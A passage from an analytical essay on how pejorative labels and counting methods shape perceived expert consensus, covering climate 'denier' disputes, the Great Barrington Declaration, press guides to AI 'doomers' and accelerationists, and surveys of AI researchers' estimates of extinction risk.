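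Naomi Oreskes, a historian of science at Harvard, answered in the same newspaper, in an article that Common Dreams (2015) reprinted. She warned of a "new, strange form of denial" which held that renewable sources couldn't meet the world's energy needs, and noted that some climate scientists were saying so. Oreskes relied on studies by Mark Jacobson of Stanford and others, which found that wind, water and solar power could replace fossil fuels without new nuclear plants. She considered nuclear power slow to build and expensive. She had spent years documenting how industries delayed regulation, so she had reason to be wary of a new argument that the obvious remedy would not work.

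Curry (2015), in *The new climate ‘deniers’*, called the article "idiocy". Power Line, a conservative blog, responded with a label of its own, calling Oreskes one of the more extreme "climatistas".

The two sides agreed about the climate and about the need to stop burning fossil fuels. They disagreed about whether renewable energy alone could replace those fuels at a reasonable cost, which is a factual question about engineering and economics. They also disagreed about whether to build more reactors, which depends partly on how much weight people give to accidents and nuclear waste. Neither is a climate science question, so the four men's expertise gave them no special authority about renewables, and they could be completely wrong about renewables without denying any climate science.

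Energy researchers had not settled the factual question either. In 2017 a group of 21 researchers, including Caldeira, published a detailed criticism of Jacobson's modelling in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, and Jacobson rejected it. "Denial" suggests refusing to accept what experts have established, but they had established much less on this question than the word implied.

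### The "fringe epidemiologists" of 2020

In October 2020 Martin Kulldorff of Harvard, Sunetra Gupta of Oxford and Jay Bhattacharya of Stanford published the Great Barrington Declaration. They argued that lockdowns were seriously damaging people's health, and that COVID-19 was more than a thousand times as likely to kill the old and infirm as the young. They recommended "focused protection", under which governments would protect vulnerable people while everyone else returned to normal life and built up immunity through infection.

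Opponents answered within two weeks with the John Snow Memorandum, published in *The Lancet* as "Scientific consensus on the COVID-19 pandemic: we need to act now". The memorandum acknowledged that lockdowns had harmed people's health and the economy. But it argued that an epidemic among the young would inevitably reach the vulnerable, who made up as much as 30% of the population in some places, and that isolating so many people would be impractical and unethical. It also said there was no evidence that infection gave lasting immunity, and it called on governments to suppress the virus until vaccines arrived.

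Both groups agreed that the virus was far more dangerous to the old and that lockdowns did harm. They disagreed about two factual questions, whether focused protection would work and how long immunity would last. They also disagreed about how to weigh deaths from the virus against lost schooling, poverty and neglected illnesses, which is a question of values. The title in *The Lancet* presented all this as one scientific consensus with one conclusion about what to do.

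Four days after the Great Barrington Declaration appeared, Francis Collins, then director of the US National Institutes of Health, wrote privately to his colleague Anthony Fauci. He described it as the work of "three fringe epidemiologists" and asked for "a quick and devastating published take down" of its premises. He also told the Washington Post that the proposal was dangerous and outside mainstream science.

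After the email became public, Collins defended his opposition to the policy, saying it would have caused a great many deaths. Bhattacharya said that officials had created an illusion of consensus by marginalising scientists who disagreed. In 2025 Bhattacharya took over Collins's former post.

"Fringe" can mean that few experts share a view or that the people who hold it are poorly qualified. Collins's email gave no figures on how many experts shared the declaration's view. On qualifications, the researcher John Ioannidis compared the leading signatories of the two documents in 2022 and found that similar proportions were among the most cited scientists in their fields. Ioannidis had himself criticized lockdowns, and citations don't show whether someone is right or how many colleagues agree with him. But his finding makes it hard to believe that only obscure scientists supported the declaration.

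Later events partly supported each group. The first vaccines arrived about two months after the declaration, so postponing infections was worth more than the declaration's supporters had assumed. But researchers later found that infection gave substantial protection against severe disease. In 2023 Collins said that he and other public health officials had concentrated on saving lives from the virus and had given too little weight to disrupted lives and children's education. He was conceding a point about values, though the label "fringe" had made the disagreement look like one about scientific competence.

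### Research on climate labels

None of these cases shows how much labels usually affect what people believe, and the academic literature on climate labels does not measure this well. In *Climate denier, skeptic, or contrarian?*, a short letter about a study that had divided climate researchers into two groups, O'Neill and Boykoff (2010) argued that grouping people with very different views under one label does little good, and that careless use of such labels would deepen the division. The letter contains no new data on how readers react. Anderegg, Prall and Harold (2010), who had worked on the study, answered with *Reply to O'Neill and Boykoff*, whose subtitle calls their method an "objective classification". A rule can be objective, in that everyone who applies it gets the same answer, and still group together people with different beliefs.

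Howarth and Sharman (2015) reviewed the literature in *Labeling opinions in the climate debate* and concluded that labels such as "sceptic" and "alarmist" help make the debate antagonistic, and that people use them to exclude or dismiss opponents of every kind. They recommended paying more attention to the reasons behind people's views. Their review examines how academics and participants in the debate use labels, so it is good evidence that the categories are inconsistent. It is weaker evidence that labels cause polarisation, because people who are already hostile tend to choose hostile words. An experiment could test for this effect by giving readers the same statement with different labels for the speaker.

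A neutral label can still misclassify researchers if the rule for applying it is too broad. One team of researchers, who had compared media coverage of climate scientists and "contrarians", later explained their definition in an *Addendum*. They had chosen "contrarian" because it was not negatively charged. They applied it to anyone who appeared in one of three places: the speakers' list of the Heartland Institute's climate conferences, the website of a group set up as a rival to the IPCC, or a database of "global warming deniers" kept by the campaigning site DeSmog. The team justified this by saying that most of the people named had expressed contrarian views or served as representatives of them. The definition could therefore include people who had done neither, such as a scientist who spoke at a Heartland conference to disagree with his hosts.

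John Cook, the founder of the website Skeptical Science, proposed a better test in *Are you a genuine skeptic or a climate denier?* (2011). He defines genuine sceptics as people who consider all the evidence, and deniers as people who reject any evidence that conflicts with what they already believe. The test has the advantage of ignoring policy, but judging whether someone has fairly considered the evidence takes time and usually some expertise. A reader looking at a list of names cannot assess that, so he will probably judge by the conclusions people reached.

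### Researchers who keep quiet

Labels can distort perceived consensus even when nobody applies them, if researchers keep quiet to avoid being labelled. Clark, Jussim and colleagues (2023), in *Prosocial motives underlie scientific censorship by scientists*, collect evidence on this from earlier surveys. In one survey of faculty at four-year US colleges, 34% said that peers had pressured them to avoid controversial research, and 25% said they were very or extremely likely to censor themselves in academic publications. The paper also reports that 91% were at least somewhat likely to censor themselves in publications, meetings, presentations or on social media. That figure could include people who hold back only on social media and have never hidden a research finding.

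Clark and her co-authors define censorship as obstructing an idea for reasons other than low scientific quality. They admit that censorship is often hard to tell from ordinary rejection, because nearly every paper has flaws that a hostile reviewer could cite, and because researchers who write bad papers sometimes believe they have been censored. They argue that scientists who censor others often mean well, and may want to protect a colleague's career or prevent extremists from misusing a finding. Whatever the motive, if journals publish the evidence for a claim and obstruct equally good evidence against it, the claim will look well supported even if it is probably false.

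A separate survey, *Taboos and Self-Censorship Among U.S. Psychology Professors* (Clark, Fjeldmark and colleagues, 2024), gives more direct evidence about perceived consensus. The researchers first interviewed 41 scholars to find out which conclusions were taboo in psychology. They chose ten, mostly about race, sex and discrimination, and asked professors how confident they were that each was true and how reluctant they would be to share their beliefs about it at a professional event. For every conclusion, some professors were certain it was true and others were certain it was false. Professors who were more confident that the taboo conclusions were true censored themselves more.

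If researchers who believe a taboo claim are less willing to speak than those who reject it, a divided profession would look more united than it is. Suppose 50 professors believe the claim and 50 reject it, and that 40% of the believers and 80% of the others are willing to speak. An observer will hear 20 people support the claim and 40 oppose it, and mistake an even split for a two-to-one majority.

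The survey covered several possible penalties for speaking openly, including pejorative labels and harm to students and colleagues through guilt by association. Almost all the professors worried about social sanctions, and tenured professors were as afraid as untenured ones. Yet most opposed punishing colleagues for their conclusions and felt contempt for people who tried to have papers retracted on moral grounds. Professors may therefore overestimate how hostile their colleagues are, though a small hostile minority can still damage a career.

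Only 470 of the 4,603 invited professors answered any questions, and the most fearful may not have responded. The percentages also don't apply to AI, because psychologists who make claims about race and intelligence face a different kind of disapproval than AI researchers do when they doubt that superintelligence is near.

The evidence from AI is mostly anecdotal and points in both directions. In 2015 Stuart Russell described colleagues who were more worried about AI in private than they admitted in public. Ten years later, Salvaggio wrote that a sceptic was "the worst thing you can be in the AI world". In the policy discussions he had attended, people who raised doubts apologised for sounding sceptical and insisted that they weren't. Salvaggio goes to conferences on the dangers of advanced AI, where doubt about its progress is unwelcome. In a company's product team, the worriers may be the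 ones who apologise. An outsider could get opposite impressions of the field from these two settings, even if the people in them privately held similar views.

### When dissent does harm

In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), Oreskes and Erik Conway showed that some dissenters were not simply following the evidence, which makes labels harder to condemn. Tobacco companies knew that smoking was dangerous and paid for research and publicity to keep the question open. One company wrote in a 1969 memo that "doubt is our product". A small group of physicists, several with distinguished careers in weapons research, disputed the harm from tobacco and later from acid rain, ozone loss and global warming, often outside their own fields. *From nuclear winter to climate change* (Oreskes, 2015) draws on the book to describe the political uses of scientific dissent. When an interviewer for Skeptical Science asked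 Oreskes whether anything had changed since the book, she replied that campaigners had long recruited "fresh voices", so even what looked new was an old practice.

If a researcher would dispute a finding whatever the evidence, the fact that he disputes it is not evidence against it. Outsiders should ignore his dissent, and a label that helps them do so is useful. Calling him a "sceptic" is not neutral either, because it credits him with an open-mindedness he lacks. *Counteracting climate denial* prefers "denial" for this reason.

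The philosophers Justin Biddle and Anna Leuschner tried to state when dissent is harmful to science itself. In *Climate Skepticism and the Manufacture of Doubt* (2015), they point out that climate scientists have had to spend time answering an endless series of poor objections, and that personal attacks may discourage researchers from studying a topic or stating their conclusions plainly. They propose that dissent from a hypothesis is harmful in this sense if it meets four conditions together:

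- Wrongly rejecting the hypothesis would probably have severe consequences for society.
- The dissenting research violates established standards of the field.
- It takes great care to avoid errors that would be costly to producers, at the expense of errors that would harm the public.
- The two kinds of error fall largely on different people.

Industry-funded tobacco research fits the conditions well. Wrongly concluding that cigarettes are harmless kills smokers, while wrongly concluding that they are dangerous costs manufacturers money. None of the conditions concerns which policy a researcher supports. Hansen's argument for nuclear power would not meet them, because he did not reject any hypothesis of climate science.

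In *The Fight Against Doubt* (2018), Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann argue that nobody can apply such criteria reliably, because scientists often disagree about the proper standards and good research sometimes departs from them. People with different values will also disagree about which consequences are severe and whose risks matter more. A test that depends on these judgements will catch some legitimate dissenters and miss some harmful ones. Their other objection applies to all three cases above. Blaming dissenters for inaction encourages the public to think that policy would follow automatically if scientists agreed, which hides the disagreements about values that remain.

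The objection is convincing for disputes that are still going on. Each side in the dispute over the Great Barrington Declaration could use the first condition against the other. Opponents could say that wrongly rejecting the case for restrictions would cost many lives, and supporters could say that wrongly accepting it would do lasting harm to poor children. The second condition is hard to apply to AI, because there is no established method for estimating the probability that people will lose control of a future system. The remaining conditions would seem to count against researchers at AI companies who play down the danger, since the companies make the profits and the public bears much of the risk. But those conditions alone can't distinguish a researcher who is protecting his employer from one who has looked at the evidence and isn't worried.

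De Melo-Martín and Intemann are less convincing about cases with good documentary evidence. A test can be unreliable in borderline cases and still give clear results in others. The tobacco companies' internal documents show what they knew and what they were paying for, and no reasonable difference in values makes that acceptable research. It therefore makes sense to reserve accusations of bad faith for specific, documented conduct, such as concealed funding or suppressed results. Such evidence usually takes years to come out, so people who apply labels during a dispute seldom have it, and a researcher's policy position is no substitute.

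### Press guides to the AI dispute

In September 2026, after an Anthropic researcher resigned in protest and several chief executives called for a slowdown, news organisations published guides to the people arguing about AI. Most guides sorted people both by what they believed about the danger and by what they wanted done, while some used only one of the two.

The AFP guide in The Standard puts five people among the "doomers", four mainly for a belief and one, Max Tegmark, mainly for a policy. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known researchers in the field, are included because they warned about AI's dangers. Eliezer Yudkowsky is included for predicting that a sufficiently powerful AI would wipe out humanity, and Dario Amodei for leaving OpenAI, which he thought was not taking the dangers seriously enough. Tegmark, a physicist, is included for organising the 2023 letter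 that called for a pause.

AFP's guide describes the accelerationists as "diametrically opposed" to the doomers, but defines them largely by policy, as people who have faith in technology, make their fortunes from it and fundamentally oppose regulation. The same section mentions Yann LeCun, who has dismissed warnings of existential danger as overblown. Africanews printed the guide with headings, so LeCun's name appears there under "Build, build, build". The reason given for including him is a technical judgement, and the guide doesn't report his view on regulation. In 2015 LeCun supported precautions and ethics panels even though he thought the danger remote.

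NPR used more camps and a wider range of criteria:

| Guide | Camp | What puts someone in it | Kind of criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Standard | Doomers | Warning about AI's dangers or calling for a pause | Mostly belief |
| The Standard | Accelerationists | Faith in technology, opposition to regulation, financial interest | Mostly policy |
| NPR | Safetyists | Fear of catastrophe, safety research, public calls for regulation | Belief, work and policy |
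| NPR | Effective altruists | Concern for humanity's long-term welfare, funding of safety research | Values and funding |
| NPR | Tech right | Opposition to regulation, support for US dominance in AI | Policy |
| NPR | AI ethics | Attention to present harms over hypothetical ones | Priorities |

The additional camps give a more accurate picture than AFP's, since they separate people who fear extinction from people who worry about biased or intrusive systems. But the boundaries are unclear. NPR explains that effective altruists generally fund safety work, while safetyists do the research and campaign for regulation. Yet it lists Yudkowsky as an effective altruist, although he is known for research and advocacy. Xataka puts him among the "rationalists", a community interested in how to reason better, though all three guides report the same opinion of AI from him.

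Even the division between research on present harms and research on extinction is less clear than it looks. Bristow and colleagues describe two stereotypes, which they call "Ethics" and "Alignment", and then list what the groups have in common, which is easy to miss if one looks only at their quarrels. Both think that technology companies usually don't take their responsibilities seriously, and they support many of the same regulations. They disagree about a technical question, though this isn't apparent from the regulations they support. People in the Alignment group generally think that developers will eventually be able to build systems that nobody can control, while people in the Ethics group think that this is very unlikely in the foreseeable future.

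Headlines tend to report what researchers believe about AI's dangers but not which policies they support. The summary of Euronews' *Doomers vs boosters* (2026) contrasts Amodei, who warns that AI could wipe out humanity, with Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, who calls this nonsense. The columnist Rikki Schlott moderated a similar debate between Tegmark, the "doomer", and the AI researcher Oren Etzioni, the "optimist". Her article *The Biggest AI Risk May Be the Rush to Regulate It* reports that both thought AI should be regulated, but that Etzioni was terrified of what politicians might do out of fear of something they didn't understand. A reader who saw only the labels would not have learned that the two men agreed on the need for regulation, or that Etzioni had doubts about how governments would go about it.

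Because AFP defines one camp mostly by belief and the other mostly by policy, a researcher can belong to both or to neither. Someone who thinks extinction is a real possibility but opposes regulation because he expects it to entrench the largest companies meets both definitions. Someone who thinks the danger is overblown but supports strict testing meets neither, so a journalist who uses only these two labels will misclassify him.

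The Indian Express avoided some of this sorting by listing the questions in dispute: whether AI systems have become dangerous enough to justify slowing down, whether companies' voluntary promises are enough, whether governments should impose restrictions, and whether an American slowdown would be credible if China did not accept similar limits. Krueger and Amodei would both answer yes to the first question, but Krueger wants companies to stop building more powerful systems, while Amodei wants them to continue more slowly so safety work can catch up.

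## How agreement among experts is counted

Researchers have usually measured expert agreement by counting signatures on public statements, classifying published papers or surveying experts directly. Each method needs a rule for who is an expert and another for what counts as agreeing, and policy positions can affect the count through either rule.

### Signatures

The best-known count of signatures is *Expert credibility in climate change*, the 2010 study by Anderegg and colleagues that O'Neill and Boykoff objected to. It examined whether scientists who accepted the main conclusion of the IPCC's 2007 report, that people had very probably caused most of the recent warming, had better credentials than those who rejected it. Without surveying anyone, the researchers counted 903 people as convinced because they had contributed to the report's volume on physical science or signed one of four statements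 supporting the IPCC. They counted 472 as unconvinced because they had signed at least one of twelve prominent statements criticising it. Three people were in both groups.

The study then counted each person's climate publications and classed only those with at least 20 as climate researchers. This removed about a tenth of the convinced group and four-fifths of the unconvinced. The unconvinced made up 34% of the original list, 10% of those who passed the threshold, and 2% to 3% of the 50, 100 or 200 people with the most publications. The study's headline figure, that 97% to 98% of the most active climate researchers supported the IPCC's conclusions, comes from these most-published groups. The 34% means very little, since it depends on how many statements each side had circulated.

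The choice of statements allowed policy positions to affect the count. One of the four statements used to identify convinced scientists was the 2007 Bali Declaration, whose signatories asked governments to at least halve greenhouse gas emissions by 2050. Scientists who accepted the physics but thought the target unwise had a reason not to sign, and would be missing from the count unless they had signed another statement or worked on the IPCC report. Working on the report is also imperfect evidence of belief, because someone can write a few pages on clouds without endorsing the overall conclusion.

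O'Neill and Boykoff criticised the division into two groups, and Jarle Aarstad, in another letter, objected that credibility doesn't make a scientist right. The authors replied that people who have to manage a risk can't wait for certainty. That is a reasonable defence of asking what credible experts think, but it doesn't show that signatures are a good way to find out what they think. Publication counts also have a weakness, because if editors favour papers that agree with the majority, dissenters will have fewer publications and look less expert.

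The main result would hold even if many researchers were misclassified. Only about five of the 200 most published researchers were classed as unconvinced. If a tenth of the other 195 had private doubts, the unconvinced would still make up only about 12%.

### Papers

In *Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming in the scientific literature* (2013), Cook and colleagues classified papers instead of people. Dellsén's example of 97.1% comes from this study. They collected 11,944 abstracts published between 1991 and 2011 that mentioned "global warming" or "global climate change". Volunteers recruited through Skeptical Science rated what each abstract implied about the cause of the warming. Two people rated each one without seeing the authors' names. They initially disagreed on about a third of the abstracts, so they reviewed those again, and another person settled any remaining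 disagreements.

| What the abstract conveys | Number of abstracts |
|---|---|
| People cause more than half of the warming | 64 |
| People cause warming, with no figure for how much | 922 |
| People cause warming, by implication only | 2,910 |
| No position | 7,930 |
| The cause is uncertain | 40 |
| People cause little or none of it | 78 |

The first three rows add up to 3,896, which is 97.1% of the 4,014 abstracts that addressed the question. These abstracts endorsed the claim that people are causing global warming, but very few attributed more than half of the warming to people. The study didn't cover whether warming was dangerous or what governments should do about it.

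Some critics divided by all 11,944 abstracts instead. David Legates and colleagues accepted only 41 of the 64 in the top row and reported a consensus of 0.3%. This counts every author who didn't give a figure as disagreeing, although someone writing about coral reefs has no reason to estimate how much of the warming humans caused. Cook's team also asked authors to rate their own papers, and 1,200 did. They said that about a third of their papers took no position, compared with two-thirds of the abstracts. Of their papers that did take a position, they said 97.2% endorsed human-caused warming.

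Policy affects this count through the 2,910 implicit endorsements. One of the study's examples is an abstract mentioning that storing carbon in soil is important for mitigating climate change. The author presumably thinks carbon causes warming, but he may be a soil scientist who took this from climatologists, so his paper adds little independent evidence.

The economist Richard Tol made a similar point in a 2014 reanalysis in *Energy Policy*, arguing that many of the papers were irrelevant to the cause of climate change because they were about its effects or ways of limiting it. He also thought the sample was unrepresentative and the ratings unreliable, and estimated that correcting the raters' errors would lower the consensus to 91%. Cook and colleagues replied that this correction would require about 300 more abstracts rejecting human-caused warming, which Tol had not identified. He had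 applied the same pattern of errors to every category, so a small error rate among thousands of neutral and supportive abstracts produced a large number of rejections that did not exist.

The reply refutes the 91% figure but doesn't answer the objection about relevance. Tol wrote that he had no doubt the literature overwhelmingly supported a human cause for climate change, so a reader who took his attack on the 97% figure as an attack on climate science would have misunderstood his position.

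Surveys avoid the problem of relevance by asking scientists what they think. In 2009 Peter Doran and Maggie Kendall Zimmerman reported that 82% of the 3,146 earth scientists who answered their survey thought human activity was a significant factor in changing global temperatures. Among climatologists who published mainly on climate change, 75 of 77 agreed, compared with 47% of economic geologists, who study mineral and fuel deposits. Cook and others who had run climate counts later concluded that agreement rises with expertise in climate science. All of these counts benefit from a fairly precise question and a recognisable group of specialists, both of which surveys about AI and extinction lack.

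### Four questions about extinction

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run the longest series of surveys of AI researchers. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, describe the edition of October 2023, which 2,778 people answered. All had recently published in one of six leading AI conferences and journals. Each was randomly given one of three questions about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species":

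| What causes the outcome | Answers | Median | Share saying 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

These answers can't all be right. The median probability given for extinction from losing control of AI was twice the median for extinction from AI by any route, even though the second includes the first. Psychologists have long known that people often judge a specific scenario more probable than a vaguer one that includes it, perhaps because the specific one is easier to imagine.

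In a fourth question, all respondents were asked to assume that "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, would exist at some point, and to divide 100% among five outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad. The average for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 9%, compared with 16.2% for the general extinction question. Having to divide the total among five outcomes probably lowered the estimate. The assumption should, if anything, have raised it, since some respondents may have doubted that such machines would ever exist.

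Wording affected forecasts of progress even more. Respondents gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, but a 50% chance of being able to do every job only by 2116. A job is a collection of tasks, so the two dates should be close. Grace and colleagues reported this gap but could not explain it.

These results are a good reason not to care whether a median is 5% or 10%. Still, between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on how AI Impacts worded the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, so this opinion was common among the people who replied.

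AI Impacts collected answers for the next edition in December 2024 but published it only in September 2026, as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The Hungarian business site Portfolio reported in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) that the median answer to the general extinction question had doubled to 10%. Opinion had changed much less than this suggests. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% as soon as half the sample says 10% or more. Across all three versions of the question combined, the share who said 10% or more rose from 47% to 51%, while the average answer to the general question rose from 16.2% to 18.3%.

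The answers were also more than 18 months old when they were published, and they don't reflect how researchers reacted to the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents of summer 2026.

### How a median became "kills us all"

In November 2026 the Washington State public affairs channel TVW quoted Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute on AI Impacts' findings. He described the median view as "a 10% chance that this technology kills us all if we keep building it". The 10% figure is correct, but the rest of his description differs from the question that researchers answered.

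The researchers surveyed gave a single probability for either extinction or a similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, in which people might survive but never again control their own future. Someone who thought extinction had a 3% chance and disempowerment another 7% would have answered 10%. The answers therefore don't show what chance researchers give to AI killing everyone.

The question also omitted the condition "if we keep building it". Respondents who expected governments to step in should have given lower estimates than they would have for unrestrained development. This error works in the opposite direction from the first, so Scher's figure could be too high or too low for his claim.

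A median also isn't a view most people share. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, notes that a quarter of the answers were 1% or lower and another quarter were 25% or higher. He is right that there was no consensus on 10%, but his conclusion that the field "can't agree on anything" goes too far, because researchers could disagree about the probability and still agree that it isn't negligible.

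Another 10% estimate was in the news at the same time. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that he thought the chance of AI causing human extinction within the next decade was greater than 10%. The summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) attributes this estimate to "AI safety researchers at Anthropic" and changes the period to "this decade". The survey's 10% is a much less alarming estimate than Hubinger's, because the survey's general question had no deadline and included disempowerment, but a reader who saw both could easily have thought they confirmed each other.

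Other personal estimates are just as hard to compare. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists two. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk of extinction at about 50% without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown.

### Who answers and who refuses

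Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 survey after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said that many of them came from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He particularly disliked having to assume that machines would one day outperform people at everything, because not every AI researcher thinks they will. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part but regretted it because he thought the survey encouraged speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen.

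Dietterich's complaint about the assumption applies to the question with five outcomes but not to the three questions in the table, which mention only "future AI advances". Van Erven's complaint applies to most of those three. Grace replied that it was important to know whether most AI researchers saw extinction as a concern, and that at least one survey should include the question.

If people who share Dietterich's opinion refuse to take part, the remaining answers will overstate how worried the field is. This bias could be large, because 15% of the researchers invited in 2023 took part, and 10% in 2024. AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives Grace's reasons for thinking it is small. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few people quit over the mention of extinction. The median was also 5% among respondents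 who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, and worry about those effects is unlikely to be why they took part.

This last check is convincing on whether worried researchers were especially keen to reply, but it can't detect sceptics who chose not to. AI Impacts has only a tiny informal poll on that, which suggested that about a tenth of non-respondents might have had reasons connected with their opinions. Suppose this is right, that all of them would have answered below 10%, and that the other non-respondents resemble the people who replied. The share giving at least 10% would then fall from 47% to 43% in 2023 and from 51% to 46% in 2024. The 2024 share would still be a large minority, but the median would drop back below 10%.

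The worry could be rare among researchers only if the response bias were much bigger. If only 30% of the researchers invited in 2023 would have said 10% or more, that 30% must have been about twice as likely to reply as the others. None of the groups that AI Impacts could compare differed by that much. Women, for example, replied at about two-thirds of the average rate.

Recruiting people differently can have a far larger effect. The organisers of a public event on AI risk at Harvard asked the audience a slightly altered version of the general extinction question, which added the condition that AI development would be "unimpeded". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median answer before the event was in the range of 40% to 60%, about ten times that of the AI researchers in 2023. The added condition and the gap of more than two years may explain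 some of the difference, but people who attend an event on AI risk are also likely to be worried about extinction from AI already.

### Different questions about danger

A survey by University College London seemed to contradict AI Impacts. The team asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question, "What worries you most about AI?", and sorted 3,718 answers by hand. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, subtitled "Our survey suggests not", reports that only 3.4% named existential risk. Malicious use was the most common answer at 10.6%, followed by misuse and misinformation.

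The answers don't support that conclusion, because a person's greatest worry isn't their only one. Someone who gives extinction a 10% chance in the distant future, and is certain that fake videos are already swaying elections, could sensibly name the videos. How the answers were sorted also matters, since another 4.0% went under "alignment and control" and 1.0% under "disempowerment", both of which AI Impacts might have considered part of the same concern. AI Impacts puts the survey's response rate at 4%, lower than that of its own survey.

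The two surveys are compatible. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 86% of respondents said that false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, more than for any other scenario. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with the wrong goals ranked seventh of eleven scenarios by the share of respondents who were extremely concerned. It seems that many AI researchers think extinction is possible but few regard it as the main problem with AI. The UCL question is useful for finding out what researchers have on their minds, but it is a poor measure of how dangerous they think AI could become.

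MIT's expert study collected probabilities but used a much lower threshold for catastrophe. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer several rounds of questions and can revise their judgements between rounds. In late 2025, 272 experts assessed 24 risks. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, so a cyberattack with losses above that amount would qualify even if it killed no one.

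The experts estimated the probability that each of 24 risks would lead to catastrophe by 2030, under two scenarios. Their average estimate was above 10% for 18 of the risks if organisations and governments added no new safeguards, but for only five if organisations and governments made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The other 13 fell below 10% even though no expert had changed their mind about the technology. A newspaper could accurately report either number, but readers would get very different ideas of what the experts believed.

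The MIT team stated the policy to assume for each forecast, so the experts didn't each have to guess about future regulation. But on the team's website, the summary in *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* introduces stronger controls, enforceable rules and international coordination with the sentence "Experts point to three implications". The experts had rated probabilities, vulnerability and responsibility. The case for stronger controls rests on the website's own argument that most risk management systems would consider a 10% risk intolerable. Many of the experts may well agree, but the forecasts didn't measure whether they do.

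In October 2026 the website Cybernews polled 103 people who had published or contributed to AI papers, including preprints. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report on the poll, gives results on both technical and policy questions. About 30% thought it very plausible that a self-improving AI system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33% thought it somewhat plausible. On policy, 39% wanted to slow development of the most advanced systems, 16% wanted a temporary halt and 26% wanted to keep the current pace.

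Journalists reported this differently. Playtech's headline said almost 40% called for a slowdown. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported that more than half favoured "slowing or stopping", which combines the two groups and omits that the halt would be temporary. Even if the 103 had been a random sample, the margin of error on the combined 55% would be about ten points either way, so it isn't safe to say that most researchers agree.

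The poll's policy answers also do not necessarily reflect fear of runaway AI. Only 20% named misaligned AI as the greatest risk of the next ten years. More named misuse by humans, or effects on society such as the concentration of power. Based on the percentages, about 56 people wanted a slowdown or a halt and 21 were most worried about misalignment, so at least 35 of the 56 must have been more worried about something else or given no answer.

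### What researchers think their colleagues believe

An outsider who can't find a good survey may ask a researcher what the field thinks. The NLP Community Metasurvey of 2022 tested how well researchers could answer that question in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. Julian Michael and colleagues asked NLP researchers whether they agreed with various controversial statements and how many others they guessed would agree.

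Respondents' guesses about their colleagues' views were often badly wrong. One statement was that scaling up existing methods, with the computing power and data that could exist this century, would be enough to solve any important practical problem in the field. Respondents guessed that 47% would agree, but only 17% did. They also underestimated how many of their colleagues thought that linguistic structure and ideas from other disciplines were important.

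The 327 people in the main analysis were about 5% of the researchers the survey was meant to represent, so the guesses could have been more accurate about the field than about the sample. But if 47% of the whole field agreed about scaling, those who disagreed would need to have been more than four times as likely to take part as those who agreed. Researchers more likely misjudged their colleagues, possibly because companies building ever larger models got most of the attention, which made their view seem more popular than it was.

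Grace and colleagues report that 36% of respondents to the Metasurvey thought it plausible that decisions made by AI could cause a catastrophe this century "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war". "Plausible" could mean a 1% chance to one person and 30% to another, so some of the 64% who disagreed may have thought such a catastrophe just as likely as some who agreed did.

Researchers can also dismiss other people's fears while having some of their own. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 55% of those asked attributed people's concerns about future AI risks largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. A journalist who asked these researchers about public fears would have heard mostly reassurance. But in the same survey, the median estimate of the probability of extinction or a similarly bad outcome was at least 5%.

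### Who counts as an expert on AI risk

In climate science, narrowing the count to specialists mostly removes people who know less about the question. Specialists on AI risk are harder to identify. Estimating the chance of extinction requires some idea of how AI systems work, how companies and governments will behave, and how to forecast unprecedented events. Few people are good at all of these. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting.

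Different definitions give very different answers. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Ezra Karger and others, who asked several groups for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100:

| Group | Median | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.10% to 0.75% |
| Experts on nuclear and biological risks | 2% | 1% to 4% |
| AI experts | 3% | 0.5% to 10% |
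| Experts on existential risk in general | 4.75% | 1.9% to 14% |

The groups were small, so most of these differences could be due to chance, but the gap between the superforecasters and the experts on existential risk is too large to explain that way. People usually start studying existential risk because they think it is serious, so counting only those experts would partly predetermine the result, but excluding them would discard many of the people who know the arguments best. Field's survey had a similar problem, since it couldn't show whether worry or knowledge came first.

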